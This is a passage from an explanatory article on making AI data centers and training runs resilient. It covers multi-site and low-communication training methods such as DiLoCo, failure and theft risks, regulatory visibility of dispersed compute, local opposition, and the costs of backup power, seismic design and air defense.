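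Moving models between data centers is already routine in some kinds of training. In one test in *TensorHub* (2026), chips in a second data center waited 7.8 seconds for new weights in each 68-second training step. Better scheduling cut the wait to 2.5 seconds, and only the first two chips had to wait.

Priority rules set out in advance who keeps service when there is too little for everyone, much as electric utilities try to spare hospitals during rolling blackouts. AI providers already limit how many requests each customer can send, so they would need only a modest addition to their software. Deciding who qualifies is harder, because every customer has a reason to claim that its work is essential. Providers could charge extra for priority, which would discourage false claims but might put trading firms ahead of clinics. Regulators would probably have to reserve some priority for emergency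 and health services, regardless of what those services pay.

An operator that loses data centers can serve more requests with its remaining capacity by switching to a smaller model. If it lost two of three sites, it could still answer every request by moving all users to a model that needs a third of the computing. Serving everyone with the original model after the same loss would require spare capacity of twice the load. The smaller model's answers would be worse, so customers with critical uses need to test it before they depend on it.

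A hospital could also keep a fallback on site. Nvidia (2026) describes running large models on eight DGX Spark desktop machines, which it sells for roughly $4,000 to $5,000 each, or $32,000 to $40,000 for the set. The set would draw about two kilowatts, which an emergency generator could easily supply, but it would probably serve only a few people at a time rather than a whole hospital.

A contract with a second provider costs little if it reserves no chips, but it may be of little use after a regional disaster, when every customer with such a contract would ask for the same capacity. Amazon's Gulf customers could move to other regions partly because they needed ordinary servers, which are much easier to find at short notice than AI accelerators. Guaranteed capacity costs about as much as owned capacity, unless several customers share a reserve and their main sites are unlikely to fail together.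 The second provider also needs to use different sites from the first, because a customer who used Anthropic's models as a backup for xAI's could lose part of both to one earthquake in Memphis.

### Training one model at several sites

A company can split a training run across several sites from the start, instead of restarting it elsewhere after a loss. Most companies that do so want more power than one place can supply. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks for this purpose.

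In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different data, and all the groups average their gradients before the next step. This averaging is quick inside one building but slow between cities. Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, estimate that a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need links of about 10 terabits per second to exchange full updates every second. Distance also adds delay, and even tens to hundreds of kilometers can leave chips waiting, according to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026).

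Good scheduling can hide most of that delay. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then repeated the run with half the chips in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Each site combined its own gradients, then exchanged the result with the other site in chunks while the chips kept computing. The divided run was more than 96 percent as fast as the original. The trial was small, though, compared with a campus of several hundred thousand chips.

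Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extends the idea to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Sending 16 bits for each of the model's 72 trillion parameters over a link of 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's travel time through the fiber adds 24 milliseconds. The chips need nearly 5 seconds to process each batch of data, so sending the parameters would slow training by at most 5 percent. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, so the estimate depends on companies laying a lot of new fiber.

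Google and Microsoft already connect large sites but publish little about the efficiency they lose. Google trained its first Gemini model at several data centers, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs that are about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. A regional blackout could stop all four. Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a link of 136 terabits per second over 83 km but gives no results for any model.

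Sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, *M* sites start with the same weights θ and each trains alone for *H* steps. Site *i* ends with weights θᵢ, and the sites then share only their average change:

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

A second optimization step applies this change to the shared model, and the next round begins. Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends a different piece of the model at each step, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once.

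The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites work at different speeds. A central program combines the updates that arrive in time and continues without the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training.

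Groups outside the largest companies have trained models over much weaker connections. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit network and reports negligible harm to the model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet links. The model scored close to conventionally trained models of similar size, but they used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days.

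| Trial | Parameters | Sites and connection | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 340 billion | 2 sites, 1,000 km apart | Under 4% of speed |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | 1 gigabit per second | "Negligible" effect on the model |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Internet | No controlled comparison |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 4 US regions, 2–5 gigabits per second | 0.3 points on benchmarks, in related tests |
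| Agora | 8.6 billion | 330 internet nodes | 37% of computing efficiency |
| Microsoft Fairwater | Not public | 2 sites, 1,100 km apart | Not public |

Public trials of low-communication methods have still used models far smaller than the leading ones, though *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods improve relative to ordinary training as models grow. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly measured how well models predict text and gave little evidence of how they perform after fine-tuning. A Google team partly filled that gap in 2026, when it found no harm to later training stages.

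### More sites, more points of failure

Spreading one run across several sites does not by itself make it more resilient, as the earlier example of ten sites showed. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud division, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part can hold up the whole job while the other chips sit idle. Suppose a run needs all 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan, and each works 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the run can proceed 97.7 percent of the time (0.999^23). It would lose about eight days a year, compared with nine hours for a run at one site. Broken fiber would add to the delay.

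Microsoft's Atlanta site also has less protection from blackouts than an ordinary data center. The company chose a location with a reliable grid supply and left out on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips. It says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability for the price of 99.9 percent. Availability of 99.99 percent allows an average of 53 minutes of downtime a year, so a four-day blackout would use up 110 years' worth. Microsoft may be right to accept the risk for training, but users would notice an outage if the same chips were serving them.

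In Nvidia's trial of synchronized training, both sites held the entire model and everything needed to continue training it. If one site had burned down, the other could have restarted at about half speed. This protection comes from having those copies and software that can restart with fewer chips, so an operator could get much of the same protection by sending checkpoints to a second site.

Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by letting the remaining sites keep training when one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work. A conventional run spent 58 percent if it could drop failed groups and 27 percent if it could not. Of the two conventional results, Douillard's summary chart shows only the 27 percent,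 which makes the improvement look larger than it is against the better method.

These simulations are better evidence about broken chips than about destroyed regions. Most of the failed chips came back, and Google used thousands of real chips to stand in for more than a million. The syncer, another shared part, runs on ordinary processors, with one portion for each group of chips. The design relies on that portion still working when the chips fail. A fire would destroy both if they were in the same building, so the operator would need another copy of the syncer's data elsewhere.

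A long absence can also make the finished model worse. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites that missed some rounds of updates while training a model with 22,000 parameters. Missing 2 percent of rounds had no clear effect on the model's error. Missing 21 to 25 percent raised the error by about 7 percent when the outages were short and 16 percent when they were long. A language model with 70 million parameters was only about 2 percent worse when sites missed a fifth of the rounds, but Reddy ran that test once and stopped early in training.

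Reddy also found that a connection that corrupts data can do more damage than one that fails completely. Each update includes scale factors that set the size of whole blocks of numbers. When one in a million of the bits in these factors was wrong, the language model's training collapsed. Operators therefore need to discard any damaged update, even if that means missing a round.

### Theft, monitoring and local opposition

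Using more sites protects against accidents but increases the risk of theft, because every site that trains or serves a model needs a working copy, and a thief can steal the model from any of them. If each site has an independent 1 percent chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft rises from 1 percent with one site to 9.6 percent with ten. To reduce this risk, a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems.

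The calculation exaggerates the conflict in two ways. Many thefts would probably be committed over the network or by employees, and that risk depends more on who has access than on the number of buildings. Stored backups also add much less risk than working copies, because the owner can encrypt them and keep the key elsewhere. The owner can avoid losing the key in the same disaster by dividing it among five people in different cities, so that any three can restore it.

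Transformer describes the worry that dispersed training would make it harder for governments to know who has enough computing to build a leading model. A company could also keep each site below the size at which reporting rules apply. Outside researchers would see less too, since Epoch AI's inventory leaves out many small sites. Inspectors checking compliance with an international agreement would have to visit more sites and account for more network traffic.

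How much dispersal hinders oversight depends on who is dispersing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes linked gigawatt campuses from networks of small contributors. Microsoft's campuses are easy to find, and the company has disclosed its 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber. Training by small contributors over the internet is much harder to monitor, but it is still small in scale. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Agora's model took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, or nearly 20,000 times as many. Regulators can therefore allow large companies to spread out as long as reporting rules cover the combined computing of all sites that work on one model.

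Dispersal also means persuading more communities to accept data centers. A Gallup survey in March 2026 found that 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, points to the noise and pollution of gas generators near homes, which have led to lawsuits against xAI. Ten small sites with their own turbines could bother more people than one remote campus. They would also put smaller loads on more local grids, so more places would need new equipment, but any one site would disturb its grid less when it disconnected.

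### The case for one large campus

Microsoft says it packs chips closely together because the speed of light is "a key bottleneck" in connecting them. By this reasoning, longer distances waste time on very expensive equipment. Its Fairwater data center has two stories so that engineers can place racks above one another and shorten the cables. Liquid cooling also allows the chips to sit closer together, and every chip on the site can exchange data with every other.

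Epoch AI also sees practical advantages in a single campus, which needs only one set of permits and one skilled workforce and gives engineers fewer connections to manage. It can also run any method that works across distant sites, while a new method that needs much more communication might work only in one place. Epoch AI expects companies to build the biggest single sites they can, and to use dispersed ones mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts.

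Microsoft's construction program weakens the argument from physics. The company put its second Fairwater site 1,100 km from the first because land and power were available there, and Russinovich now considers training across regions necessary. Nvidia's trial suggests the loss of speed can be small. Some newer work, such as generating synthetic data or letting a model practice tasks, is also easy to divide because sites can work longer without exchanging data.

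Smaller sites may also get power sooner. Epoch AI reports that American grid requests above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. It cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts of data centers if they agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Utilities often prefer several smaller customers to one large one, because a smaller customer is easier to replace if it goes bankrupt.

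The concern about future training methods is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how much communication between chips they will need. This is a good reason to have some large campuses, but it doesn't apply to the chips that serve users. A chatbot handles each request separately, and a group of chips in one building can usually process the whole request. A company could keep its biggest training runs on one campus and still spread the chips that serve hospitals over several grids.

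### Underground and defended sites

Owners can also strengthen their existing sites, and backup power is the easiest measure to price. Lorica cites a report that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, or $2 billion per gigawatt. A site with one gigawatt of servers draws about 1.3 gigawatts in total, so at that rate its generators would cost $2.6 billion, about 6 percent of the site's capital cost. The generators would help only if the storm that cut grid power did not also cut the gas supply.

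Earthquake protection usually costs less when it is included from the start than when it is added to a finished building. A 2013 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that designing ordinary buildings in Memphis to the national seismic code added a few percent at most to construction costs. Epoch AI puts the cost of everything except computing hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt, so a 3% increase would be $420 million. Keeping the chips running would cost more, because the owner would also have to brace the cooling pipes, racks and transformers.

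No company appears to have published the cost of putting a gigawatt of AI chips underground. If building underground doubled the $14 billion, the total cost of a site would rise by about a third, nearly three times the cost of the reserve for losing one site in ten. The site would also have to remove a gigawatt of heat. Norway's Lefdal data center, in a former mine, uses cold water from a fjord, but most sites would need large cooling units on the surface, where drones could hit them and the power lines. Burying the chips would protect the most expensive equipment and shorten rebuilding, but an attack on the cooling or power lines could still shut the site down.

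A Patriot air defense battery costs roughly $1 billion with its missiles, about 2 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. Each interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, so guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones make more sense against large numbers of drones. The UAE already had Patriot batteries when drones hit two Amazon sites there. Private companies generally can't operate such weapons, so governments would have to decide which data centers to defend and who should pay.

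Missile defense favors concentration, because one missile-defense battery can cover a single campus but not ten campuses in different states. For most American sites, earthquakes, storms and blackouts are more likely than missiles, so a billion dollars would buy much more protection if spent on backup power, stronger cooling systems and spare transformers than on missile defense.
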